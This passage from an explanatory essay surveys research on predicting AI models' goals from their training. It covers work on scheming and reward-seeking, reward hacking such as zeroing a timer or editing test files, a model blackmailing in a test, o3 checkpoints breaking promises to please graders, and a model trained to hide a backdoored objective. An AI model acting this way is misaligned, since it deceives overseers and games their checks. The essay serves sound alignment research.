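Wider experience can make the prediction possible. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients in training had the first level, with the same recovery rates. The system would then predict that 90 to 100 per cent of patients would recover with treatment 1 and 45 to 55 per cent with treatment 0. Recovery would be at least 35 percentage points higher with treatment 1, so an observer could rule out treatment 0. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot rule out any choice if the system learns that something about the patients has changed but not how.

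The limits are wider still when the system's goal may differ from the intended one. Suppose the system's goal is to improve some measure that is also good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where patients recover. In the original example, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.64 and the upper limit rises from 0.8 to 0.82. If nothing connects that measure with recovery, the limits are −1 and 1, the widest possible. These calculations apply to people who can see only what the system does. Researchers who could read its beliefs or goals from its internal activity might predict more.

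### Motives that fit training equally well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, have tried to predict which motives training will produce in more capable systems. Mallen set out their account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* in late 2025. In their account, a model's decisions result from many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that affect its actions. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. A motive is a pattern that promotes whatever actions the model predicts will lead to a certain result.

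The account uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a model that writes software, the graph starts with the model's actions. These affect how many tests the code passes and what score it gets from a reward model, which together determine the reward. A higher reward strengthens the patterns that produced the actions, which gives them more influence when the company deploys the model. That influence then has further effects, such as giving the model power over a longer period.

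To estimate how strongly training favours a motive, we work out what a model with that motive would do, then trace how those actions would affect the motive's influence in deployment. Training can favour a motive even if its goal doesn't cause selection. For example, a model's motive might be to raise the reward figure stored in a log file. Editing the file without changing the reward used for updates won't strengthen the motive. But if the model's best option is to pass more tests, the reward used for updates will rise along with the logged figure, and training will favour the motive.

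In the simplified graph, three kinds of motive can fit training as well as possible:

| Kind of motive | What the model pursues | Why training favours it | Likely behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, influence in deployment, or something closely connected with them | It aims directly at what selection depends on | Probably still doing whatever training would reward |
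| Scheming | A long-term outcome that influence in deployment would help to bring about | The model performs well in order to gain that influence | Trying to gain long-term power |
| A "kludge" of motives | Several narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Together, the aims produce the best-scoring behaviour | Depends on the mixture, and may be much like behaviour in training |

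On the generalized selected effects theory, any of these motives could have the same selected function, because any of them would have persisted in a model by producing the same rewarded behaviour. The company could therefore know that function and still not know whether it had deployed a schemer.

The motives can produce different behavior in a suitable test. Developers could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model whose goal is reward would accept, even though it predicted that the developers would then retrain it. A model whose goal is influence in deployment would refuse and hide that goal. A schemer might also behave well, but it could instead do something that risks its deployment, such as copying its weights to another computer. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore accept that schemers may not fit training perfectly.

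The motives developers intend may also fit training less well than reward-seeking does. If some of the tests are wrong, a model that cares only about writing correct code will fail them, while a model that wants reward will write whatever passes. But training does not always find the best-scoring behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their method to Bayesian inference, in which a motive's final probability depends on both its initial probability and how well it fits. In an invented example, the intended motive starts out ten times as probable as reward-seeking, and training favours reward-seeking by a factor of four. The intended motive is still 2.5 times as probable at the end. If two motives fit training equally well, their relative probability doesn't change.

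Conflicting considerations affect the initial probabilities. Pre-training on human text may make some motives more likely, including the ones that developers describe to the model. A single general motive may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of narrow ones, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming. Many possible long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out in each case how good performance serves its long-term goal, so a preference for quick computation favours the other two kinds of motive. Mallen and Shlegeris don't assign numbers to these considerations, so their account doesn't establish which kind of motive is most likely.

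The graph also leaves out much of how companies develop models. Developers test a model before release and may retrain it if they dislike what they find. This process works against simple reward-seekers, but it may favour schemers that can recognise a test. Training might also change a model's beliefs without changing its motives. For example, a model that loses reward for refusing to cheat on a faulty test might come to believe that the developers wanted it to cheat.

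The order of events in training can also matter. If a model is penalized early for a crude form of cheating, it may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. In a 2026 follow-up, Mallen said that the most important omission was the effect of a model's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of its motives. He also expects models to influence one another during deployment, for example through shared memories, much as culture shapes human motives. In that case, even a complete record of training would leave out some of what shaped a model's motives.

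### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems whose main aim is reward. In his view, reward changes a system by strengthening the computations that led to the reward, and those computations need not have been about reward.

Turner gave the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot may discover that it could press the button itself. Turner saw no reason to expect it to do so, because nothing in its training had strengthened an interest in the button. If the robot cared about tidying up, it would have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would make it care more about the button and less about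 rubbish. People avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

Turner considered the objection that training selects systems for getting high reward. He replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when rubbish goes into the bin, its scores are equally consistent with a desire for reward and a desire for rubbish in the bin. This is a good reply to anyone who infers the goal from the scores alone. But it leaves both goals possible, so Turner also needed his argument about which computations training strengthens.

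In 2025, Turner revised his 2022 argument, which held that a system would know nothing about reward early in reinforcement learning, so other aims would take hold first. Large language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Some of their early computations could therefore be about reward, and training could strengthen those computations. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may imitate the stereotype that clever AI systems want reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not make reward a system's main aim unless its developers deliberately encourage this.

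Some critics think Turner's argument applies only to a narrow and outdated class of systems, citing how often language models cheat on tasks. Turner distinguishes cheating from seeking reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem may only have the goal of passing the tests. It would be a reward optimiser in his sense only if it reliably chose reward over completing the task when it could have only one.

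The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. In one reported case, a model that had to reduce a program's running time altered the timer so that it showed zero. This could be described as interfering with the reward or as finding an unintended way to get a good measurement. Which description is right depends on what the model would do if it could get a good measurement or a high reward, but not both.

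### From functions to interests

Some philosophers have used selected functions to argue that things without feelings can have interests. Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* examines this argument, which comes mostly from biocentrists, who hold that every living thing deserves moral consideration. Water seems good for a tree and acid seems bad for it, even if nobody cares about the tree. Biocentrists explain this by the tree's functions. Its roots have the function of taking up water, so watering the tree helps it achieve its own ends. On this view, the tree can have an interest in water without wanting anything.

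According to the philosopher John Basl, something is good for an organism without feelings if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if it frustrates one. Something is an end of the organism if there was selection for it among individual organisms in the ancestral population.

Critics object that artifacts have functions too. A chef's knife has a sharp edge for cutting, so the argument seems to imply that blunting the knife harms it. Most people find this absurd and conclude that the argument fails. Basl accepts that artifacts have interests. Gary Varner tried to exclude artifacts by counting only functions that come from natural selection, but this would also exclude organisms that biologists design and build, even if they were otherwise like natural ones. It might also include some clay crystals, which may undergo natural selection. Moosavi agrees that the argument fails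 if it defines functions by past selection, and defends a version that uses a different account of function.

If Basl is right about artifacts, a trained model could have interests whether or not it feels anything. His definition for organisms would need adapting, since many models have no ancestral population, but evidence about training would then help identify a model's interests. If the evidence showed that training had selected a chatbot for agreeing with its users, agreement would be good for the chatbot on his account. The evidence could not show that Basl's account is correct or that the chatbot has feelings. It also would not settle whether people have a duty to protect the chatbot's interests, because, as Moosavi points out, having interests is at best a necessary condition for moral consideration.

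The coin experiment shows that such interests can differ greatly from a system's goals. If the selected function of the agent's running is to get the coin, an extended version of Basl's account implies that getting the coin is good for the agent, even though it runs past the coin. A philosopher who bases interests on present goals would say that moving right is good for it. Sentientists, who hold that only beings with feelings have interests, would want to know whether the agent can feel anything, which we can't learn from its function or its goal.

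## Experiments that change or trace the training

Developers can repeat a model's training with one condition changed, which biologists can seldom do with the evolution of a trait. Suppose a company's summarising model writes long summaries, and the company suspects that its graders rewarded length. It can go back to a checkpoint from before the grading began, remove the effect of length from the scores, and train again. If the new model writes short summaries, the original would probably not have become wordy without the reward for length. The original scores alone may not show this, because the longer summaries were often more complete too.

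Rerunning training from an early checkpoint tests how the trait arose. If the company instead continues training the finished model without the reward for length, it tests whether that reward was maintaining the trait. The second test matters more to philosophers who define functions by recent selection.

If the model becomes wordy in the rerun too, the original training may still have selected for length. The graders' preference for completeness might have been enough to produce long summaries, so removing the reward for length would not shorten them. The trait may also come from an earlier stage of training. Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 model used blackmail in a test scenario. It considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which let the model fall back on tendencies from pre-training.

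Reruns also differ by chance. A random seed is the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training, such as the initial weights, the order of the examples and the sampled actions. Changing only the seed can change what a model learns. To use invented figures, let H1 be that a reward makes a trait appear in 90 per cent of runs, against 10 per cent without the reward, and H2 that the trait appears in half of all runs either way. A developer trains one model with the reward and one without, and only the first has the trait:

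likelihood ratio = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 3.24

Three such pairs of runs, with different seeds, would give a ratio of about 34. A single pair is weak evidence unless the developer already knows that the seed makes little difference.

### Correct answers in one position

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran paired training of this kind on language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to reward correct choices. The correct answer appeared at A, B, C or D at random in one version of the training, and always at A in the other. In the second version, as in the coin experiment, every reward was correct, but a model could earn it by pursuing either of two goals, answering correctly or choosing A. They then tested the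 models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

After ordinary training, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67 per cent of the answers right and chose A 33 per cent of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it got 26 per cent right and chose A 99 per cent of the time. Both versions used the same questions, so the fixed position must have caused the difference. But larger Qwen2.5 models trained on the same questions with the same rewards kept solving the problems and rarely took the shortcut of choosing A, so the rewards alone didn't determine the result.

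Some models that took the shortcut could still do the maths. One problem asked how much more one juice box cost than another. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that the difference was two dollars, option D, but then chose A. Another language model judged that in about 66 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, the reasoning supported the right answer but the choice was wrong. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the figure at 19 per cent.

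The habit could spread to questions unlike those in training. The team asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 trials when killing was option A, and never when it was option B. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the option's position rather than favouring killing. Most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option in either position.

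The researchers then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with the answers shuffled. Some recovered almost completely, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70 per cent of trials when killing was option A, and two runs of this model chose A for about 84 per cent of questions on a small general-knowledge test. A disposition can outlast the conditions that favoured it, and a developer who retested the model only on maths could miss it.

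### Training on one goal after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such leftovers from the training history. They trained small neural networks to find an object in an 8-by-8 maze. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gave 12 possible goals. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for every other move. Each attempt used a new maze.

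The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for three million steps. They then copied every agent eight times and trained each copy for another three million steps on a different red or black goal. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190 agents with a second object in the maze that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

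To measure an agent's preferences, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 moves. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal in training, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs, in 100 mazes per pair.

The agents' preferences between objects were mostly consistent, though nothing in the training required this. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs of objects to give every object a single score. In 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. This figure measures how consistent the preferences were, and doesn't show that anyone could predict them from the training.

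The preferences depended on more than the latest reward:

- **Some features attracted the agents more than others.** An agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest effect.
- **Old preferences survived new training.** An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.
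- **Old preferences could block new ones.** An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

The blocking makes sense if the agent learns only as much as it needs. An agent that already goes to red things will find red crosses without paying much attention to their shape. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals, which learn little about a new signal for food if an old one already predicts the food.

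Brown and Young built this idea into a method for predicting preferences, which they call latent policy gradients. It treats an object's value to the agent as the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If v is the value of the only object in the maze, then

probability of reaching the object = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Their program simulates each stage of training by raising the value of the goal towards a fixed target, and divides the increase between the goal's colour and shape:

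increase in a feature's value = (target − present value of the goal) × the feature's share

Suppose for simplicity that all values start at 0, the target is 1.4, and colour and shape split each increase equally. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.7 because it is red, so training on red crosses adds only another 0.7. This raises red to 1.05 and cross to 0.35, half the value cross would have reached without the earlier stage. A red diamond is now worth 1.75 and a red cross 1.4, so the agent prefers the diamond, although its most recent training rewarded only crosses. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, it would have preferred the cross.

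The actual method estimates the shares from the data. With the fitted parameters and values starting at 0, the cross shape gets about two thirds of the increase when the goal is a red cross, and red gets more than half when the goal is a red diamond. The method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Its 57 parameters are the same for every agent.

Brown and Young compared the method with versions that ignored part of the training history. They counted how often each version correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often, again leaving out near-ties:

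| Information used | Counting "neither" as an outcome | Comparing only the two objects |
|---|---|---|
| All training goals, in order | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| All training goals, ignoring their order | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Only the last goal | 77.3% | 71.7% |

These percentages could be too favourable, because they come from the same agents the method was fitted to. But the method did almost as well on agents left out of the fitting. On a measure of the gap between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is perfect, it scored 0.153 for these agents and 0.151 when it was fitted to all the agents. Treating all outcomes as equally likely scored 0.368. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two, it scored 0.185, about half the score for treating all outcomes as equally likely.

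Knowing the earlier goals clearly helped, but the method still got about a fifth of the choices between two objects wrong. Knowing the order of the goals improved the predictions very little. Order does matter when two goals share a feature, so the small improvement may reflect a weakness of the method. The method is also less accurate because it adds up separate values for colour and shape, when an agent might value red crosses without much valuing other red things or other crosses.

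Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so an odd preference in a single agent might be due to chance. Patterns that hold across many agents are more reliable. The bias towards shape may be specific to the image-processing network they used, and a language model's goals may not divide into anything as simple as colour and shape.

### The same answers with different instructions

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) kept the answers in the training data the same and changed the instructions that came with them. They wrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After being trained to imitate these answers, the language model GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when answering ordinary questions on other subjects.

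The team then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out when they tested the model. This time the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the added instruction was to use capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish in ordinary lower-case letters. In both cases, the training answers were the same as before.

The likely explanation is that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. In pre-training and in this kind of imitation, the push towards an answer is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. For example, if a model had a 1 per cent chance of answering an English question in Spanish, the push towards Spanish would be 0.99. If the instruction raised that chance to 98 per cent, the push would be only 0.02, about a fiftieth as strong. The model can produce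 the required answer by following the instruction, so training puts little pressure on it to change how it behaves without one.

Tan and colleagues applied the same method to a more serious problem. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe models that learned to write insecure code and then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. When Tan's team added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, the wider bad behaviour became much rarer, though the model still wrote insecure code. A longer instruction telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error also worked. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

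These results count against the claim that the behaviour a developer approves is enough to determine what the model becomes. Someone could defend the claim by counting the circumstances as part of the behaviour. On that view, speaking Spanish when told to is different behaviour from speaking it unprompted, so the two versions of the training encouraged different things. This defence is reasonable, but it means that an auditor needs the instructions as well as the answers. The defence also doesn't explain why Mishra's larger and smaller models learned different things from the same questions and rewards.

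Tan and colleagues trained their models by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but they mention other work in which a similar method reduced cheating under reinforcement learning. Certain instructions can still bring back the unwanted behaviour after training. Training GPT-4.1 with the instruction to speak Spanish also made it use capitals less, and the team could not explain why.

### Correlated responses to training

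In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a language model's payoff in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The model learned to betray a cooperative opponent. It also became more selfish in the dictator game, where a player decides how much of a sum to give away, and on questionnaires about social values and narcissism. Similarly, when breeders select for one trait, others often change too because the same genes affect them (pleiotropy), which biologists call a correlated response.

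A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let g₁ be the direction in which changing the weights makes betrayal more likely, and g₂ the direction that makes selfish answers in the dictator game more likely. After a small training step of size α along g₁,

change in selfish answers ≈ α(g₁ · g₂)

With two weights, let g₁ = (1, 0.5), g₂ = (0.8, −0.2) and α = 0.1. Selfish answers increase by about 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07, although nobody rewarded them. The product g₁ · g₂ plays the same role as shared genetic variation in the equation for endurance and heart mass in lizards. If the product is 0, the second behaviour does not change, at least for small steps.

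If selfish answers in the dictator game are only a by-product of the training, they have no selected function, just as heavier hearts would have none in lizards bred purely for endurance. But the training may instead have strengthened a general selfish disposition because it won points in the prisoner's dilemma, and that disposition would then produce the selfish answers in the dictator game too. Rerunning the training against an opponent that punishes betrayal would help show whether the shift came from the reward for betrayal or from training on any game at all. Researchers would also have to study the model's internal workings to tell a by-product from a general disposition.

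A correlated response can appear in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how ChatGPT models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced much of the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. The uneven distribution of mentions is strong evidence that the Nerdy training contributed, but only a rerun without its reward could show how often the models would have mentioned goblins anyway.

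Correlated responses can also be welcome. In research published on its alignment blog, OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved a model's behaviour in areas the training had not covered. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a report on another reinforcement learning experiment, by contrast describes a model that learned to cheat in particular situations but changed very little elsewhere. Developers therefore can't assume either that rewarding one bad habit will produce a generally bad character or that it won't.

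### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a behaviour, since a developer can't retrain a model a million times to test each of a million examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the task as estimating how a model's output would change if an example were removed or given a different weight.

The best-known methods use influence functions. These start from the finished model and calculate how its weights would shift if one example counted slightly less:

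estimated change in weights = (1/n) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on that example)

Here n is the number of examples, and H describes the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. The method then calculates how the shift in the weights would affect the behaviour.

A model with a single weight, which learns the average of its data, shows how the estimate can go wrong. Trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, it ends with a weight of 4. If the loss on each example is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6. The estimated effect of removing that example is −6/4 = −1.5. Without it, the weight would be 2, so the true effect is −2. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because the method treats removing a quarter of the data as a tiny adjustment. In a large neural network, H is also far too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

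Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used a related method in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* to study why the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses some requests. A separate program divided the model's internal activity into features, many of which responded to a recognisable kind of request, such as one for a violent scene. The researchers kept 75 features whose activity differed between harmful and harmless requests. They then fitted a simple formula that gives each feature a weight and predicts how likely the model is to begin a reply with "I can't".

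They then took 200 training examples, half pairing harmful requests with refusals and half pairing harmless requests with helpful answers. For each example, they made a single update to the model and calculated how the weights in the formula would change. As they expected, an example that paired the request "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" with a refusal strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal. It also made refusal more likely for requests that describe religious and ethnic groups, and less likely for requests about copyright permission.

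To see whether these side effects mattered, the team retrained the model without examples whose main effect seemed to be on the wrong feature. When trained on all 200 examples, the model correctly refused or answered 79.5 per cent of 200 test requests. The score rose to 84 per cent when the team left out examples that people had picked with the method's help, but only to 80 per cent when it left out those picked by a numerical rule. The original model had scored 85 per cent, though it refused fewer of the harmful requests.

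An improvement of 4.5 percentage points on 200 requests amounts to nine requests. The researchers used one seed and did not compare the result with removing the same number of examples at random, so the choice of examples may not have caused the improvement. The formula was right only 64 to 70 per cent of the time. On the mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was right 69.6 per cent of the time, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 68 per cent of the time. The method would also miss any example that affects refusal in a way the formula doesn't capture.

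### How accurate data attribution is

The usual way to test an attribution method is to retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and compare the method's predictions with the results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each retrained on a random half of the data. A method scores well if it correctly ranks these models by how well they predict a given piece of text.

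In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as the use of "himself", and trained a second model without those sentences. If only the original model handled the property correctly, it had apparently learned to do so from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked how many of each method's ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

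For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the sentences the methods picked had the property being tested. The figure was at most 30 per cent for "himself" and similar words, although a simple word-matching program found such sentences every time. For facts such as the capital of a country, it was at most 35 per cent. These figures may understate the methods' accuracy, because a sentence can help a model learn without having the property. "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Removing one fact from the training data could also correct a model's answer about another. A model that had never seen "Warsaw" could get the capital of the Czech Republic right where the original model failed, because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer to Prague.

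An example can also rank highly even though removing it makes little difference. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the training examples that most affected whether four language models admitted that they couldn't answer a question. One such example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Deleting the chosen examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects. But rewriting their answers to encourage or discourage such admissions changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The method found examples that a developer could rewrite to influence the models, but it didn't show that those examples had caused the original behaviour.

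Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain part of this difficulty in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* by pointing out that an example's influence depends on which behaviour researchers measure, what they do to the example and how they retrain the model. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them can give a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, even when researchers calculate both effects exactly. Selected functions raise a similar problem. Whether selection favoured a finch's aggression because it helped win nest holes depends on which other finches it is compared with. A claim that an example "caused" a behaviour is clear only if researchers state what would have happened instead.

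### Missing records, cost and scale

Companies seldom publish the data, rewards and checkpoints that outsiders would need to repeat the training of a leading model. Habibi and colleagues could examine the 200 examples they had added themselves, but these do not explain why the model refused requests before it was trained on them. An outsider can still train a published model further and see what changes. This tests the effect of the new training rather than the original training.

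Retraining takes a lot of compute even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that checking one set of attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. Repeating a leading model's full training several times, to allow for differences between seeds, would take far more. Companies can more easily repeat a late stage from a saved checkpoint, but this wouldn't show what would have happened if pre-training had been different.

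Most researchers therefore experiment on small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones. In the position experiment, anyone who had tested only the smaller Qwen2.5 models would have wrongly expected the larger ones to choose A as well. Tests on small models could also miss shortcuts that only larger models can learn. A company can partly check for these errors by running the same experiment on models of several sizes, but it still has to assume that any trend continues in a much larger model.

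## Experiments that set possible goals against each other

Researchers can also keep the original training as it was and put the finished model in situations where different goals lead to different actions. Moving the coin in CoinRun did this for a small network. This is harder with a language model that may be seeking reward. Graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model that seeks reward will usually give the same answers as one that tries to do what its developers intend. If a researcher says in a prompt that the grader rewards something else, the model may not believe it. It may also recognise a test and do whatever it expects the testers to approve of.

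### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid this problem by changing what the model believes before testing it. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, train the model further on invented news articles, memos and academic papers. For example, about 4,600 documents might describe a world in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code. The documents never show an AI system obeying the grader, because the model could simply imitate that behaviour.

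An early version of the method described only one authority's preference at a time. It failed on models whose aims the researchers already knew, because they had trained those aims in. One of these models aimed to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about an EU law that required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers some feature of the code and that users prefer the opposite, while another copy learns the reverse. The researchers then compare the copies:

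grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the opposite)

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the users, and about zero if it favours neither.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gaps in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

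The researchers separately examined several other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and judged that none accounted for it. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't alone rule out better absorption, since a model that gives equal weight to users and EU law would show no gap however well it absorbed the documents.

They also tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. Different goals predict different results:

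| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| A model that wants the grader's approval | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| A model that wants to obey the leadership | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
| A model that wants to finish the task | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| A model that wants to keep its word | Keeps it | Keeps it |
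| Early o3 checkpoint | Broke it in 40% of runs | Broke it in 24% of runs |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Broke it in 87% of runs | Broke it in 9% of runs |

The late checkpoint behaved much like a model whose goal is the grader's approval. Its odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, compared with about twice as high for the early checkpoint. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

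The model's written reasoning sometimes supports this reading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late checkpoint that had to produce a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered "4". But models also act on beliefs they don't write down. On the tests for reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

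Another comparison gives better evidence that training can cause reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, and the model learned to pass by editing the files that tested its code. Højmark and colleagues gave this model and the original gpt-oss-120b short programming tasks with a choice between two ways of building a list. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for Redwood's version. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so Redwood's training had apparently taught the model to satisfy graders in general. In the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had learned to seek reward less strongly.

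### What the shift shows about a final goal

These results don't show whether the late o3 checkpoint sought the grader's approval for its own sake. A model with some other long-term aim might seek approval to avoid retraining. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both would side with the grader. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore about 1, as it is for motives that fit training equally well.

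Changing what a model believes about its scores might show whether it wants approval for its own sake or wants to avoid retraining. Researchers could write documents in which the grader still scores every answer but nobody uses the scores to train or choose models. A model that believed this would still try to please the grader if it wanted approval, but would have no reason to if it wanted to avoid retraining.

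The tests also mostly used short programming tasks, but a goal in the sense used here has to guide behaviour across varied situations. A model might reason about graders when it writes code and about pleasing the user when it chats. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and note that the o3 trend comes from a single training run.

Another weakness of the method is that training on the documents produces a slightly different model, and the researchers have to assume that only the intended beliefs have changed. They needed many attempts to make the documents work. If a new model showed no gap, they could not easily tell whether it was indifferent to graders or had not come to believe the documents. A more capable model might also notice that the documents were false.

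### A hidden goal with a known history

One way to check such methods is to try them on a model whose makers deliberately gave it a goal. In 2025, Anthropic researchers held an "auditing game" in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' answers, and to conceal this.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents that described about 50 invented biases of reward models, such as favoring film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, leaving out five of them. Finally, they had another model question it about its motives and trained it not to confess.

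The finished model also exploited the five omitted biases, which suggests that it had learned more than a separate habit for each bias and was using what it had learned about reward models from the documents. Automated questioning often made the model reveal its objective before the final stage, but almost never afterwards, even when the questioner already had that information.

Some methods that had worked on the original model also failed on the new one. One was to have the model continue a passage about an assistant that behaved strangely, instead of asking it about itself. With the original model, 11.4 per cent of the continuations revealed something about the reward models' biases. If samples are independent, an auditor who drew 20 of them had about a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one such clue:

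1 − (1 − 0.114)²⁰ ≈ 0.91

With the new model, the rate was close to zero, so an auditor who relied on this method could have succeeded with one model and failed with another that had much the same objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with the model's internal activity. Using a sparse autoencoder, a program that divides this activity into features, they found one feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective. An audit of the original model used a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the biases, an advantage that someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not usually have.

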